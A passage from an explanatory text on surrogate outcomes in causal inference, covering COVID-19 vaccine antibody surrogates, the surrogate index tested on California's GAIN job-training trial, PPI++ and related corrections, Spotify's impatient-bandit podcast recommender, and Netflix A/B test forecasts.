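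Stijven and Gilbert extend the method to complex signals by reducing them to a surrogate index, a forecast of the outcome from early signals and background features. They estimate the index from individual participants' data, pooled across all the trials and both treatment groups, then use it as the signal when they compare effects across trials. If surrogacy and comparability hold, the correlation across trials is exactly 1. If they don't, the index may still be useful, and the correlation measures how useful it is. Searching directly for the combination of signals with the highest correlation would mostly fit noise, because there are only a handful of trials.

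They applied this to COVID-19 vaccines, with antibody levels as the signal and symptomatic infection over roughly the next 80 days as the outcome. The data came from five large trials. They divided one, by the vaccine manufacturer Sanofi, according to its two stages and whether participants had already had the virus. This gave six trials of people without a previous infection. The table shows the correlations across these six trials, with 95% confidence intervals, for antibodies alone and for an index from a standard survival model:

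| Signal | Antibody level alone | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Binding antibodies | 0.33 (−0.37 to 0.83) | 0.34 (−0.46 to 0.85) |
| Neutralising antibodies | 0.47 (−0.28 to 0.79) | 0.56 (−0.34 to 0.83) |
| Neutralising antibodies, adjusted for the strains in circulation | 0.77 (0.12 to 0.91) | 0.88 (0.34 to 0.95) |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting for strains. Laboratories had tested antibodies against an early form of the virus, and the same antibody level gave less protection where other strains were spreading. The adjustment made the relation between signal and infection more comparable across trials. The index then added a smaller improvement.

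The intervals are very wide. The best index could explain anywhere from 12% to 90% of the variation in vaccine effects, based on squaring the ends of its interval. In the simulations with six trials, such intervals also missed the true value more often than they should. When Stijven and Gilbert used four copies of each trial, making 24 in total, the interval narrowed to between 0.78 and 0.93. When they instead kept the original six trials and cut the sampling variance within them to a quarter, it was still 0.43 to 0.93. A surrogate therefore needs a record of many separate trials, and enlarging a few is a poor substitute.

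A high correlation also applies only to the kind of trial that produced it, which for the vaccines means late-stage trials that companies could have run in 2020 and 2021. Stijven and Gilbert point out that it doesn't justify relying on antibodies for a vaccine that works by a different mechanism, or against new variants. They did use the index to predict how well the Sanofi vaccines protected previously infected people. The best predictions were close to the observed effects, but those effects were too uncertain for the match to be strong confirmation.

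Past trials can't reveal a harm that only a new kind of treatment has. A review of heart drugs before CAST could have included beta-blockers, which reduced deaths. If beta-blockers had also reduced premature beats, the review might have found a good correlation between the two effects, but this would not have revealed the harm from encainide or flecainide.

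## Forecasting the long-term effect of job training in California

The index that Stijven and Gilbert used for vaccines comes from economics, where the effects of a policy can take decades to appear. A government that makes school classes smaller may care most about the pupils' later earnings, but for years it has only their test scores. Athey and colleagues first circulated a method for such cases in 2016, in *Estimating Treatment Effects using Multiple Surrogates*. The *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026, with a test on a job-training programme that has nine years of employment records.

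### Two datasets and one forecast

The method combines an experimental dataset with an observational one. Both record people's early signals and background features, but only the experimental dataset records who received the treatment, and only the observational dataset records the long-term outcome. For class sizes, the experiment might cover children now at school, and the observational data might cover adults whose school test scores and earnings are both on record.

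The analyst then takes two steps:

1. In the observational data, fit a model of the expected outcome given the signals and background features, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. This is the surrogate index, and it does the same job as θ in the factored model.
2. Calculate μ for everyone in the experiment and compare its average between treated and untreated people. The difference is the forecast effect on the long-term outcome.

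If the index is linear, the forecast is the effect on each signal multiplied by that signal's weight, summed over all the signals. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3. If each maths point in the observational data goes with $40 more in annual earnings, and each reading point with $20 more, the forecast effect is 5 × 40 + 3 × 20, or $260 a year.

Athey and colleagues also give an estimator that weights the actual outcomes in the observational data instead of forecasting outcomes. The weights are based on the estimated probability that a person with given signals received the treatment. Another estimator combines forecasting and weighting, and remains valid if either set of models is correct.

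### What the forecast assumes

The forecast is right on average if surrogacy holds in the experiment, comparability holds between the two datasets, and the treatment is as good as random among people with the same background. Athey and colleagues call the last condition unconfoundedness, and random assignment guarantees it.

Comparability also requires the observational data to include people with every combination of signals and background that occurs in the experiment. If a new programme produces signals that nobody showed before, we can't learn from past data what they lead to.

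Testing surrogacy or comparability requires long-term outcomes from the experiment, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. An analyst can make a partial check sooner by using the signals behind the nine-year forecast to forecast the effects over two, three and four years as well, then comparing each forecast with the result as it comes in. In the job-training data, Athey and colleagues found that these intermediate forecasts stayed close to the actual effects, and they argue that this would have justified more confidence in the nine-year forecast within three or four years.

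### Six quarters against nine years

Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) was a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. The research organisation MDRC ran a randomised trial of it in six counties. Riverside County urged participants to take any job they could find, while other counties put more emphasis on training. In Riverside, 4,405 people took part in GAIN and 1,040 were in the control group. Only 22% were working in the quarter before the trial.

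Over the next nine years, GAIN raised the average share of Riverside participants in work by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The effect was large at first and then declined, so anyone who assumed the early gains would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect. Averaged over the first six quarters, the effect was 11.7 points, and this running average took about six years to come close to the nine-year figure.

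Athey and colleagues tested whether a surrogate index could have estimated the long-term effect sooner. They used Riverside as the experiment and hid its long-term outcomes. For the observational data, they used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid their treatment status. The signals were each person's employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, and the background features included the same measures from before the trial. The table gives the results for employment in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

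| Quarters of signals | Average effect so far | Forecast of nine-year effect | Treatment gap at equal signals | County gap at equal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (1.3) | 1.1 (0.3) | 5.2 (1.0) | 0.8 (0.5) |
| 3 | 10.4 (1.1) | 4.2 (0.4) | 2.4 (0.9) | −0.6 (0.4) |
| 6 | 11.7 (1.0) | 6.1 (0.6) | 0.4 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| 12 | 10.8 (1.0) | 6.5 (0.7) | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.5 (0.3) |
| 24 | 8.5 (1.0) | 6.4 (0.9) | −0.5 (0.3) | −0.5 (0.1) |

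With six quarters of signals, the index forecast an effect of 6.1 points, close to the actual 6.4. The two alternative estimators gave 6.3 and 6.5. For earnings, the forecast was $239 a quarter and the actual effect was $249.

The last two columns test the assumptions using outcomes that the forecast did not use. The treatment gap is the difference in nine-year employment between treated and untreated people in Riverside who had the same signals and background. Surrogacy requires this gap to be zero. After one quarter it was 5.2 points, so most of GAIN's effect did not yet show in the signals. After six quarters it was 0.4 points, well within sampling error. In the first few rows, the forecast and the treatment gap add up to roughly the actual effect, because the forecast leaves out the part of the effect that the signals have not yet captured.

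The county gap is the same comparison between Riverside and the other counties, and here comparability failed. Among people with the same six quarters of signals, those in Riverside went on to work 1.1 points less, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The forecast was still accurate, and it was even closer with 12 quarters of signals, although the gap was wider. A gap of the same size at every level of the signals lowers the outcomes of treated and untreated people equally, so it cancels out when we compare them. A gap biases the forecast only if its average size differs between the signal levels that the treatment makes more common and those it makes less common. A failed test of comparability is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the forecast effect is wrong.

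Three features of this test made it easier than many real applications. First, the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which contributed about 30% of the total effect and which the index did not have to forecast. For the other 30 quarters, the figures imply an average forecast of about 5.0 points, still close to the actual effect of about 5.3.

Second, the observational data came from people on welfare in the same state and the same trial. A 2019 version of the study instead fitted the index on Riverside's treatment group and applied it to the other counties. That version correctly predicted that the effect on earnings would be largest in Riverside and smallest in Los Angeles.

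Third, establishing that six quarters were enough required the nine-year outcomes. An analyst who stopped after three quarters would have forecast 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 5.0, and would have had no warning that this was too low. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies, so that evaluators of a new training programme could look up how many quarters to wait.

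*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) reanalyses the GAIN data with a form of regression that limits the weight on any one signal. The forecasts came closer to the actual effect when the signals covered 32 quarters instead of 16, and when they included earnings and welfare receipt as well as employment. But adding signals also tends to make a forecast less precise.

### Why the forecast is more precise than the outcome

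The six-quarter forecast had a standard error of 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year comparison. The 35% reduction that Athey and colleagues report comes from the 2019 version, where the standard errors were 0.7 and 1.1 points. It seems odd that a forecast could be more precise than the result it predicts.

The index gives a more precise estimate because much of what happens to people over nine years has nothing to do with the treatment. Suppose GAIN works entirely by changing which job a person gets first. Later layoffs, illnesses and house moves affect both groups alike, but they still add noise to a direct comparison of nine-year employment. The index leaves this noise out because it uses only what the early signals predict. If the index is known exactly and the signals predict a quarter of the variation in the outcome, the standard error is half that of a direct comparison, which would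 need four times as many people to be as precise.

This benefit depends on surrogacy. The index discards all variation that the signals don't predict, whether that variation is noise or a real effect that doesn't pass through the signals. For example, the GAIN forecast from a single quarter had the smallest standard error in the table, 0.3 points, but was the least accurate. Its 95% interval was about 0.5 to 1.7 points, while the actual effect was 6.4 points.

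Athey and colleagues show that this trade-off is general. The index improves precision most when the signals leave much of the outcome unexplained and reveal little about who received the treatment, but these are also the conditions under which a violation of surrogacy can do the most harm.

### When keen users click more

Like the devoted readers in the bookshop example, keen users can make surrogacy fail even if the treatment is random and affects the outcome only through the signal. Suppose a website's owners want to forecast how a design change will affect retention, the share of users still active a year later. Their early signal is the number of clicks a week. Each extra weekly click raises retention by 1 percentage point. Half the users are keen. These users make four more clicks a week than the others on average, and their keenness separately adds 24 points to their retention.

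Clicks also vary within each group, with a standard deviation of 2. In the site's past data, each extra click is then associated with an average increase of 12.5 percentage points in the chance that a user is keen, which adds 24 × 0.125, or 3 points of retention. The click itself causes 1 more point, so retention in the past data is 4 points higher for each extra click.

The design change adds half a click a week for everyone without making anyone keener. The index forecasts a gain of 0.5 × 4, or 2 points, but the true gain is 0.5 × 1, or 0.5 points.

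The surrogacy assumption fails here. A user who makes six clicks with the new design would have made 5.5 with the old one, so they are less likely to be keen than a user who makes six clicks with the old design. Retention is therefore 1.5 points lower with the new design at the same number of clicks.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants broadly agreed that indices fitted to a platform's observational data would be biased, for example because people with more free time are both more active now and more likely to stay. The paper cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that varied the number of advertisements. Many observational methods, including some with detailed controls, gave biased estimates of the advertisements' long-term effect, and some got its direction wrong.

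The same bias could have arisen in GAIN if motivated people found work early and also kept it. The close match at six quarters suggests that the bias was small or that other errors offset it.

### Forecasting before any outcomes arrive

An analyst who doubts surrogacy but has no long-term outcomes from the experiment can still ask how wrong the forecast might be. If outcomes can be arbitrarily large and no other assumption replaces surrogacy, the data are consistent with any effect. Employment is limited to between 0% and 100%, but even with that limit, Athey and colleagues found that six quarters of GAIN data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and 12.4 points. When they kept surrogacy and dropped comparability instead, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped.

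The 2019 version narrows the range by also assuming a limit on how much of the variation in nine-year employment the treatment could explain. The actual figure was 0.66%. With a limit of 1%, the estimated range excluded zero after five quarters of signals, but with a limit of 5%, it took 18 quarters. An analyst would have to choose the limit from earlier studies of similar programmes.

*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from how strongly the treatment and the outcome are still related among people with the same signals and background. If the analyst can specify that relation, the method gives a single estimate of the long-term effect. Otherwise, it gives the range of effects that the data allow. Both the estimate and the range require comparability.

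*The Proximal Surrogate Index* uses two indirect measures of the hidden cause to try to remove its influence. In the website example, the first could be a survey of users' interest taken before the design change, scored so that keen users average 1 and the others 0. The second could be a later survey of how much users enjoy the site.

Adding the first survey to the index as a background feature would only partly help, because the survey measures keenness with error, so the index would still count some of the effect of keenness as an effect of clicks. To correct for this, the analyst uses the second survey to find a formula that predicts retention from clicks and the first survey, and whose errors are unrelated to both clicks and the second survey. In this example, the right formula adds 1 point of retention for each click and 24 for each point on the first survey. The design change adds half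 a click and can't alter a survey that users answered before it, so the formula correctly forecasts an effect of 0.5 points.

The conditions for this are demanding:

- The treatment must still affect the outcome only through the signals.
- The two measures must reflect all the important hidden causes.
- The first measure must not affect or respond to the treatment or the signals, and its relation to the hidden cause must be the same in both datasets.
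- The second measure must have no link to the outcome beyond the signals, the background features and the hidden cause.

For job training, the paper suggests using test scores from before the programme as the first measure and a later survey of confidence in job-seeking as the second. In data from Job Corps, another US training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. The method replaces one uncheckable assumption with several others, so it is most useful when there are good reasons to trust the two measures.

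### Correcting the forecast with the first outcomes

In many online experiments, users join over several weeks, so the earliest users have long-term outcomes while the rest have only early signals. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, used simulations and real data to compare the surrogate index with methods that use the long-term outcomes already available.

One of them, PPI++, measures the index's error among the early users, whose outcomes are known, and uses it to correct the forecast for all users. Suppose the index forecasts a gain of 2.0 points across all users. Among the early users, it forecasts 2.2 points, but the actual gain was 0.6. The index was 1.6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 0.4 points. PPI++ also gives the forecasts less weight if they predict individual outcomes poorly. It doesn't require surrogacy, but the early users must be like a random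 sample of all users.

In one set of simulations, each experiment had 10,000 users, and 20% of them had outcomes. When surrogacy held, the index reduced the typical error by about two thirds compared with using only the users with outcomes, while PPI++ reduced it by less than a third. Chen then let part of the treatment's effect bypass the signal, and tested whether the gap between the two estimates was large enough to reveal the violation of surrogacy.

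| Share of the effect that bypasses the signal | Index: 95% intervals containing the true effect | PPI++: 95% intervals containing the true effect | Runs in which the test detected a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 96% | 13% |
| 40% | 2% | 96% | 63% |

When a fifth of the effect bypassed the signal, the index's intervals missed the true effect about a third of the time, and the test usually failed to detect the problem. Chen calculates that any bypassing share between 9% and 37% would cause serious errors but go undetected in most experiments of this size.

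Larger experiments don't remove this blind spot. With 100,000 users, it runs from 3% to 16%. The test can detect smaller violations, but the index's intervals are also narrower, so a smaller bias is enough to make them miss the true effect.

The same problem occurred in real data from an email marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the index had a bias of about 25% and only 7% of its intervals contained the true effect. The test detected a problem in 11% of Chen's random splits of the data. The test did detect a similar violation in an advertising experiment with 14 million users.

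Chen simulated a six-week experiment in which users join over four weeks and each outcome takes two weeks to arrive. When surrogacy held, the index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the actual outcomes were after six. PPI++, the safer method, saved only about half a week compared with using the available outcomes alone.

PPI++ can also fail if the treatment's effect grows during the weeks when users join, because the early users then poorly represent the later ones. In one simulation of this, only 57% of the PPI++ intervals contained the true effect, and none of the surrogate index's intervals did. Chen recommends PPI++ as the main analysis when the early users are representative and enough of them have outcomes, with the surrogate index as a secondary check.

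*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) presents SACES, a procedure that uses the data to choose how far to rely on the signals. It starts with a reference estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy, then calculates several that do, each with a different set of signals. It uses the reference to estimate the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) of every estimate, and selects the one with the lowest error. In large samples, the selected estimate should be about as accurate as the reference or better, even if none of the sets of signals satisfies surrogacy.

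SACES also needs long-term outcomes for at least some participants. Whether a participant's outcome is missing may depend on their treatment, signals and background, but not on the outcome itself. Liu and colleagues also found that adding signals that predict the outcome makes the reference estimate more precise, but adding signals that predict only whether the outcome is missing can make it less precise.

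Neither method would have helped the evaluators of GAIN after six quarters, when no nine-year outcomes were available yet. Both methods suit experiments in which people join over a period long compared with the delay.

### Choosing newspaper discounts

A company may care less about the exact size of an effect than about which action to take. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and co-authors used a surrogate index to decide which discounts a newspaper should offer to which subscribers. The target was revenue over 18 months.

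They later compared the index with the actual revenue. Once the index included more than the first month of signals, its estimates of the discounts' average effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18-month revenue. Choosing discounts with the index also did better than the newspaper's existing practice. They could not detect any such improvement when they instead chose discounts to maximise revenue over the first one to six months.

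The most demanding comparison was with discounts chosen using actual 18-month revenue. The two sets of choices gave similar results, but the test had little power to detect a difference. Sigerson and colleagues report that low power is common when platforms check an index against long-term outcomes, because they have few long experiments.

An index is attractive because the long-term outcome is noisy, but the same noise makes the index hard to check, since any check has to use that outcome. Suppose choosing discounts with the index rather than actual revenue costs the newspaper $4 per subscriber, and the standard error of the comparison is also $4. A standard test would then detect the loss only about 17% of the time. Similarly, the discounts chosen to maximise early revenue may have brought an improvement too small for the test to detect.

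## Podcast recommendations from signals that only partly predict

When Yang, Eckles and co-authors chose newspaper discounts, they treated the surrogate index as a full replacement for 18-month revenue. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues at Spotify developed a method for signals that only partly predict the outcome. It forecasts the outcome from what has happened so far and tracks how uncertain the forecast still is. Spotify now uses it to recommend podcasts to hundreds of millions of listeners.

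### Shows that people try and shows they keep

The target metric is active days, the number of days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. A listener discovers a show when they first play part of any of its episodes.

Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe an earlier Spotify system with the same aim. It gives each possible recommendation a score:

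score = chance of discovery if displayed × expected active days after discovery.

The Spotify researchers call the two factors clickiness and stickiness. A show that fewer people try can therefore rank higher if those who try it keep listening, like item B in the bookshop example. Maystre and colleagues report that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In one experiment, their system increased the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% over 60 days, compared with a system that maximised the chance of an immediate listen.

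The stickiness model could learn only from discoveries at least 60 days old, so it gave every newly released show the same default stickiness, which was a poor guess for many of them. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the new method, reports that a quarter of new shows averaged less than 2.6 days of further listening per discovery, while another quarter averaged more than 4.6. Stickiness varied more within categories than between them, so knowing a show's category, such as true crime, did not help much.

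### Why the method does not need surrogacy

Ten days after a listener discovers a show, Spotify knows which of those days they played it on. Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald call this progressive feedback, because the outcome becomes more predictable with each day. The full 60-day record, or trace, determines the target exactly, since the target is the number of active days in it.

The surrogacy assumption would require two shows with the same activity over the first ten days to have the same expected activity over the remaining fifty. That could easily be false, since a daily news podcast and a ten-part serial may show the same activity until the serial ends.

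The method avoids this assumption by estimating a separate average for every show on every day after discovery. Early activity shifts the estimates for later days only to the extent that the two were correlated in past shows. The rest of the uncertainty remains until the show's own data from those later days arrive. These data can then override the early forecast, as they can with the residual correction of Mann and colleagues.

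Surrogacy would matter again if the trace did not determine the target. Suppose Spotify wanted to maximise the share of listeners who still subscribe a year later. A formula fitted to predict subscription from 60 days of activity would be a surrogate index, and McDonald and colleagues note that using it would require both surrogacy and comparability.

### The impatient bandit algorithm

Write θ for a show's average activity on each of the 60 days, so θ is a list of 60 numbers. The algorithm starts with a belief about θ for a new show, called a prior, which is a normal (Gaussian) distribution:

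θ ~ N(μ, Σ).

A single listener's trace Y then varies around the show's average:

Y ~ N(θ, V).

The team estimates all three parameters from past shows. The mean μ is the average daily activity across those shows. The matrix Σ describes how shows differ, including how strongly a show's activity on day 3 correlates with its activity on day 40. V describes how listeners to the same show differ.

A listener either plays the show on a given day or doesn't, so individual traces are not normally distributed. Treating them as normal does little harm because the algorithm uses only the average over many listeners, which is close to normal.

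Each day, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the latest day of activity to every listener's trace. A listener who discovered a show ten days ago contributes ten days. The algorithm leaves the other fifty out of the calculation instead of counting them as inactive.
2. It updates the belief about θ for each show, using the standard formulas for normal distributions.
3. For each new listener, it draws one possible θ for every show at random from the current beliefs, adds up the 60 days, and recommends the show with the highest total.

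Step 3 is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. A show with an uncertain forecast sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm keeps trying it. The randomness is useful when feedback is late, because an optimistic method with no random element, such as UCB, would recommend the same show to everyone until new data changed its estimates.

The algorithm can therefore learn about a show by recommending it to more people or by waiting another day to see what earlier listeners do.

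### An example with 90 listeners

The effect of incomplete data is easier to see with two outcomes instead of 60. Suppose the target is later activity, which Spotify sees only after a long delay, while it sees early activity immediately. Across shows, average early activity and average later activity each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Individual listeners vary around their show's average with a variance of 10.

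Before anyone has tried a new show, its average later activity has a variance of 1. After 90 listeners have supplied their early activity, the variance is

1 − 0.8² / (1 + 10/90) = 0.424.

More early listeners help less and less:

| Listeners with early activity only | Remaining variance of the show's average later activity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.680 |
| 90 | 0.424 |
| 1,000 | 0.366 |
| Unlimited | 0.360 |

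Early activity alone can't reduce the variance below 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, because shows with identical early activity still differ later. Once later activity is available for the same 90 listeners, the variance falls to about 0.09, if the random variation in a listener's early activity is independent of that in their later activity.

Suppose the 90 listeners' early activity is 1 unit above the average for past shows. The forecast for later activity is then 0.72 units above average. It is lower than 1 because 90 listeners are a noisy sample and the correlation is imperfect.

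Suppose a second show also has 90 listeners and its early activity is exactly average, so its forecast is 0. Thompson sampling would still recommend it about 22% of the time, and about 17% of the time even with unlimited early listeners and the same early averages. By then, a learner that treated early activity as a perfect surrogate would have stopped recommending the second show, and would have no new listeners from whom to learn that the show does better later.

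If the first show really is better, this caution means that about a sixth of recommendations go to the wrong show until the later data arrive. Collecting more early data doesn't reduce that share.

### The value of progressive feedback

Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald measure how useful the early data are with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The value of progressive feedback on day t, VoPF(t), is the mutual information between a show's average reward and all the activity seen so far, given the traces that are already complete. It therefore counts only what the incomplete traces add. With normal distributions, it equals

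VoPF(t) = ½ ln(variance given complete traces only / variance given all traces so far).

In the example, before any later activity arrives, this is ½ ln(1/0.424), or about 0.43.

The paper proves that the algorithm's expected regret per listener on day t is at most

e^(−VoPF(t)) · σ√(2K ln K / (σ²/τ² + n)),

plus a small rounding error. Here K is the number of shows and n is the number of listeners whose traces are complete. The variance of individual rewards around a show's average is σ², and the variance of the average reward across new shows is τ². Without the first factor, this is the bound for Thompson sampling that waits for complete rewards. In the example, e^(−0.43) is about 0.65, so early activity from 90 listeners lowers the bound by 35%. Unlimited early listeners would lower it by 40%.

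At one extreme, early activity carries no information about the reward. VoPF is then zero, and the average regret over T days, with m listeners a day and a delay of D days, is at most of order

(D/T) · τ√(2 ln K) + σ√(2K ln K / (Tm)).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. With 20 shows, τ = 1 and a delay of 60 days, the first term is about 0.8 after 180 days, however many people use the service. At the other extreme, where the first day's activity predicts the reward perfectly, the first term disappears and the bound is the usual one for Thompson sampling without delay, apart from constant factors.

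The bound is weak in the first weeks, when no trace is complete. With 20 shows in the two-outcome example, it is about 7.1, but a service that recommended shows at random would lose at most about 2.4 per listener. The bound is high because it includes a factor of √K, which reflects that each listener provides information about only one show. It is more useful for comparing sets of signals than for predicting the algorithm's loss.

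VoPF doesn't depend on the algorithm, because it measures how valuable the early data on a show would be if every earlier listener had received that show. Thompson sampling gives some shows very few listeners, so it has much less information about them than VoPF is based on. The proof handles this difference with a technique from *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022). The technique works because Thompson sampling gives a show few listeners only when that show is unlikely to be the best, so poor information about it matters little.

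Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald checked the theory in simulations with 20 invented shows and 25 days of activity. They divided the regret of a learner that waited for complete rewards by the regret of the impatient bandit. The theory suggests that the logarithm of this ratio should be at most about VoPF. Over 500 runs, the logarithm's curve closely resembled VoPF's for signals of low, medium and high quality. VoPF fell sharply on day 26, when the first complete traces arrived and incomplete traces added less information.

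### Simulations with real listening records

The team then used records of podcast listening on Spotify from September 2021 to May 2022. They fitted the prior on 200 shows released in the last four months of 2021 and tested the algorithm on 200 released in the first three months of 2022. The two sets contain 8.77 million traces in total, with between 2,400 and 295,000 per show and a median of 5,800.

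McDonald and colleagues calculated from the fitted prior that, with enough listeners, activity in the first eight days would account for half of the variance in average reward between shows, and activity in the first month for 95%. These shares correspond to factors of about 0.71 and 0.22 in the regret bound.

In the main simulations, the algorithm chose among the 200 test shows and made 10, 50 or 200 recommendations a day for 180 days. For each recommendation, the simulation drew a random trace from that show's records and revealed it one day at a time. The team compared four learners, all using Thompson sampling with a prior from the same past shows:

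| Learner | What it learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient bandit | All activity so far | Slightly more regret than the oracle |
| Delayed | Complete 60-day traces | Uninformed choices for the first 60 days |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener returned on the second day | Soon settled on a few inferior shows |
| Oracle | The whole trace, available at once | Lowest regret, but impossible in practice |

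The impatient bandit's advantage depended on its prior. When the team replaced it with an uninformative one, in which activity on different days is unrelated, the bandit did about as badly as the delayed learner, because it could no longer use the first ten days to predict the other fifty.

In another simulation, the service had 60 shows at a time, and each day a new show replaced the oldest. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either the delayed learner or the day-two proxy. The delayed learner was bound to do badly here because each new show left after 60 days, just as its first complete trace arrived.

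The task was easier in these simulations than it would be in practice because they drew traces at random from a show's whole record. The show's first listeners were therefore no different from its later ones, and its appeal could not change during a run.

### A test on the Spotify home page

A randomised experiment, or A/B test, on the live service avoided this limitation. It involved hundreds of millions of users over two months and changed the ranking on one shelf of the home page, "Shows you might like", which displays up to 20 podcasts that the user has never played. Spotify assigned each user at random to one of two versions for the whole test. Both ranked shows by clickiness times stickiness, and both used the same clickiness model. They differed only in how they estimated stickiness:

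- The control version used the method of Maystre and colleagues, which learned from discoveries at least 60 days old and gave newer shows the default value.
- The treatment version also used incomplete traces, through the same kind of belief updating as the impatient bandit. It adjusted its estimates to each listener's tastes.

The table gives the change from control to treatment. An impression means that a recommendation appeared on a user's screen.

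| | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Number of impressions | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per impression | Nearly +30% | Slightly lower |
| Active days per impression | Over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes of listening per impression | Over +50% | Over +10% |

Recent shows appeared about as often in both versions, so the gains came from choosing better shows and matching them to the right listeners. Part of the 50% increase in active days came from listeners discovering more shows, but the figures imply that active days per discovery also rose by at least 15%.

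Six months later, when the long-term stickiness of these shows was known, the team checked which shows had received the impressions. The treatment version had shifted impressions from the less sticky half of recent shows to very sticky ones, so early listeners had given useful information about later ones.

The A/B test did not include Thompson sampling. The treatment ranked shows by their average forecast, without deliberate exploration, because the Spotify teams running the test did not consider exploration a priority. The models also learned from discoveries elsewhere in the app, so they could gather data on a new show even if this shelf did not recommend it. The A/B test therefore strongly supports forecasting from incomplete traces, but the evidence for the full bandit algorithm comes from simulations.

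The listening figures include only listening that followed directly from a click on the shelf. They don't measure how much of it replaced something else the user would have played. After further tests on other shelves and on the podcast page, Spotify introduced a version of the method for all users.

Learning from discoveries elsewhere requires its own surrogacy assumption, which Maystre and colleagues state explicitly. Once a listener has tried a show, and given what the system knows about the listener, their future listening must not depend on whether they found it through a recommendation or a search. People who search for a show by name may be keener on it, and their traces would then make it look stickier than it is for people who find it on the home page. Maystre and colleagues consider their A/B tests evidence for the assumption. The assumption is only about how the listener found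 the show, so two shows with the same early activity can still differ later.

### What the method assumes instead

The impatient bandit assumes that new shows resemble past ones, in the sense that each is a random draw from the same distribution as the shows behind the prior. This assumption replaces comparability and can fail in a similar way. Suppose that publishers start releasing whole series at once, and the correlation between early and later activity falls from 0.8 to 0.3. In the two-outcome example, a learner with the old prior would still calculate a variance of 0.424 after 90 listeners, but the average squared error of its forecasts would be about 1.14. That is worse than the error of 1 it would make by ignoring early activity. Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald offer no guarantee about when past data will produce an accurate prior.

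The method also assumes that listeners who receive a show at different times respond alike. Formally, it assumes that each show's listeners are exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of their traces stays the same if the listeners are reordered. De Finetti's theorem shows that this is equivalent to each show having a fixed but unknown distribution of responses, from which every listener's trace is drawn independently. Random assignment makes this assumption reasonable for listeners on the same day. The assumption is stronger across days, but without it the service could not use the first listeners' responses to decide what to recommend to the next ones.

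A show with a famous host might violate it. Suppose the first 900 listeners are fans, who average 5 active days, and everyone after them averages 2. After 100 of the later listeners' traces are complete, the overall average is still 4.7. The algorithm's uncertainty also shrinks with every listener, so it explores less even as its forecast becomes less accurate. Knowing the listeners' tastes could help if the system can identify fans.

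Vernade and colleagues' model, in which signal probabilities change over time, handles this kind of change better. Their algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, would discard the fans' signals as they left its window, so its estimate would follow the fall in appeal. But it assumes that a signal has the same implications for every item. The impatient bandit allows those implications to differ between shows, though it assumes that each show's appeal stays fixed.

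Combining the two approaches would not be simple. If the impatient bandit kept only listeners from the last 30 days, it would never have a complete trace and would have to rely on the prior for the whole second month.

Qin and Russo study a milder kind of change, where outside conditions affect an experiment's results. They simulated a week-long test with 100 users a day, where responses depended on the day of the week. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats all days alike, often failed to gather the information needed to pick a good option by the end. An option can look good because the algorithm tried it mostly on good days. Their deconfounded Thompson sampling estimates the effect of each day and compares the options over the whole week. It found a nearly optimal option while giving up less reward during the test than a design that tried all options equally.

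That version suits choosing one option and keeping it, such as a page layout. It looks for the option with the best average over a period, so it would not track a podcast that is losing its audience. Qin and Russo suggest that models in which the learner adapts to change may be more natural for recommending items that lose relevance over time.

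## Long experiments on online platforms as a check on early results

Spotify could check its podcast forecasts after 60 days, but most product tests end well before that. Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical experiment on an online platform lasts between three days and three months, and that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. A few run much longer, so companies can compare the early results of these experiments with the later ones. Most of the workshop participants thought that effects seldom change direction but often change size.

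### Two weeks against two months

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for 200 Netflix tests of personalisation algorithms, which tested 1,098 new versions against existing ones. The researchers used linear regression to forecast a metric's average daily value over 63 days from its first 14 daily values. This is a form of autosurrogate, in which the short-term value of a metric stands for its long-term value. The simplest kind uses the early effect unchanged or multiplies it by a fixed factor.

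Suppose Netflix launches a version whenever its effect is positive and statistically significant. The two-week forecasts and the two-month results would have led to the same decision for about 95% of versions. The two-month results supported 79% of the launches based on forecasts, and the forecasts picked out 65% of the versions that the two-month results would have launched. Together, these rates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

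| | Two-month result: launch | Two-month result: don't launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-week forecast: launch** | 62 | 17 |
| **Two-week forecast: don't launch** | 34 | 887 |

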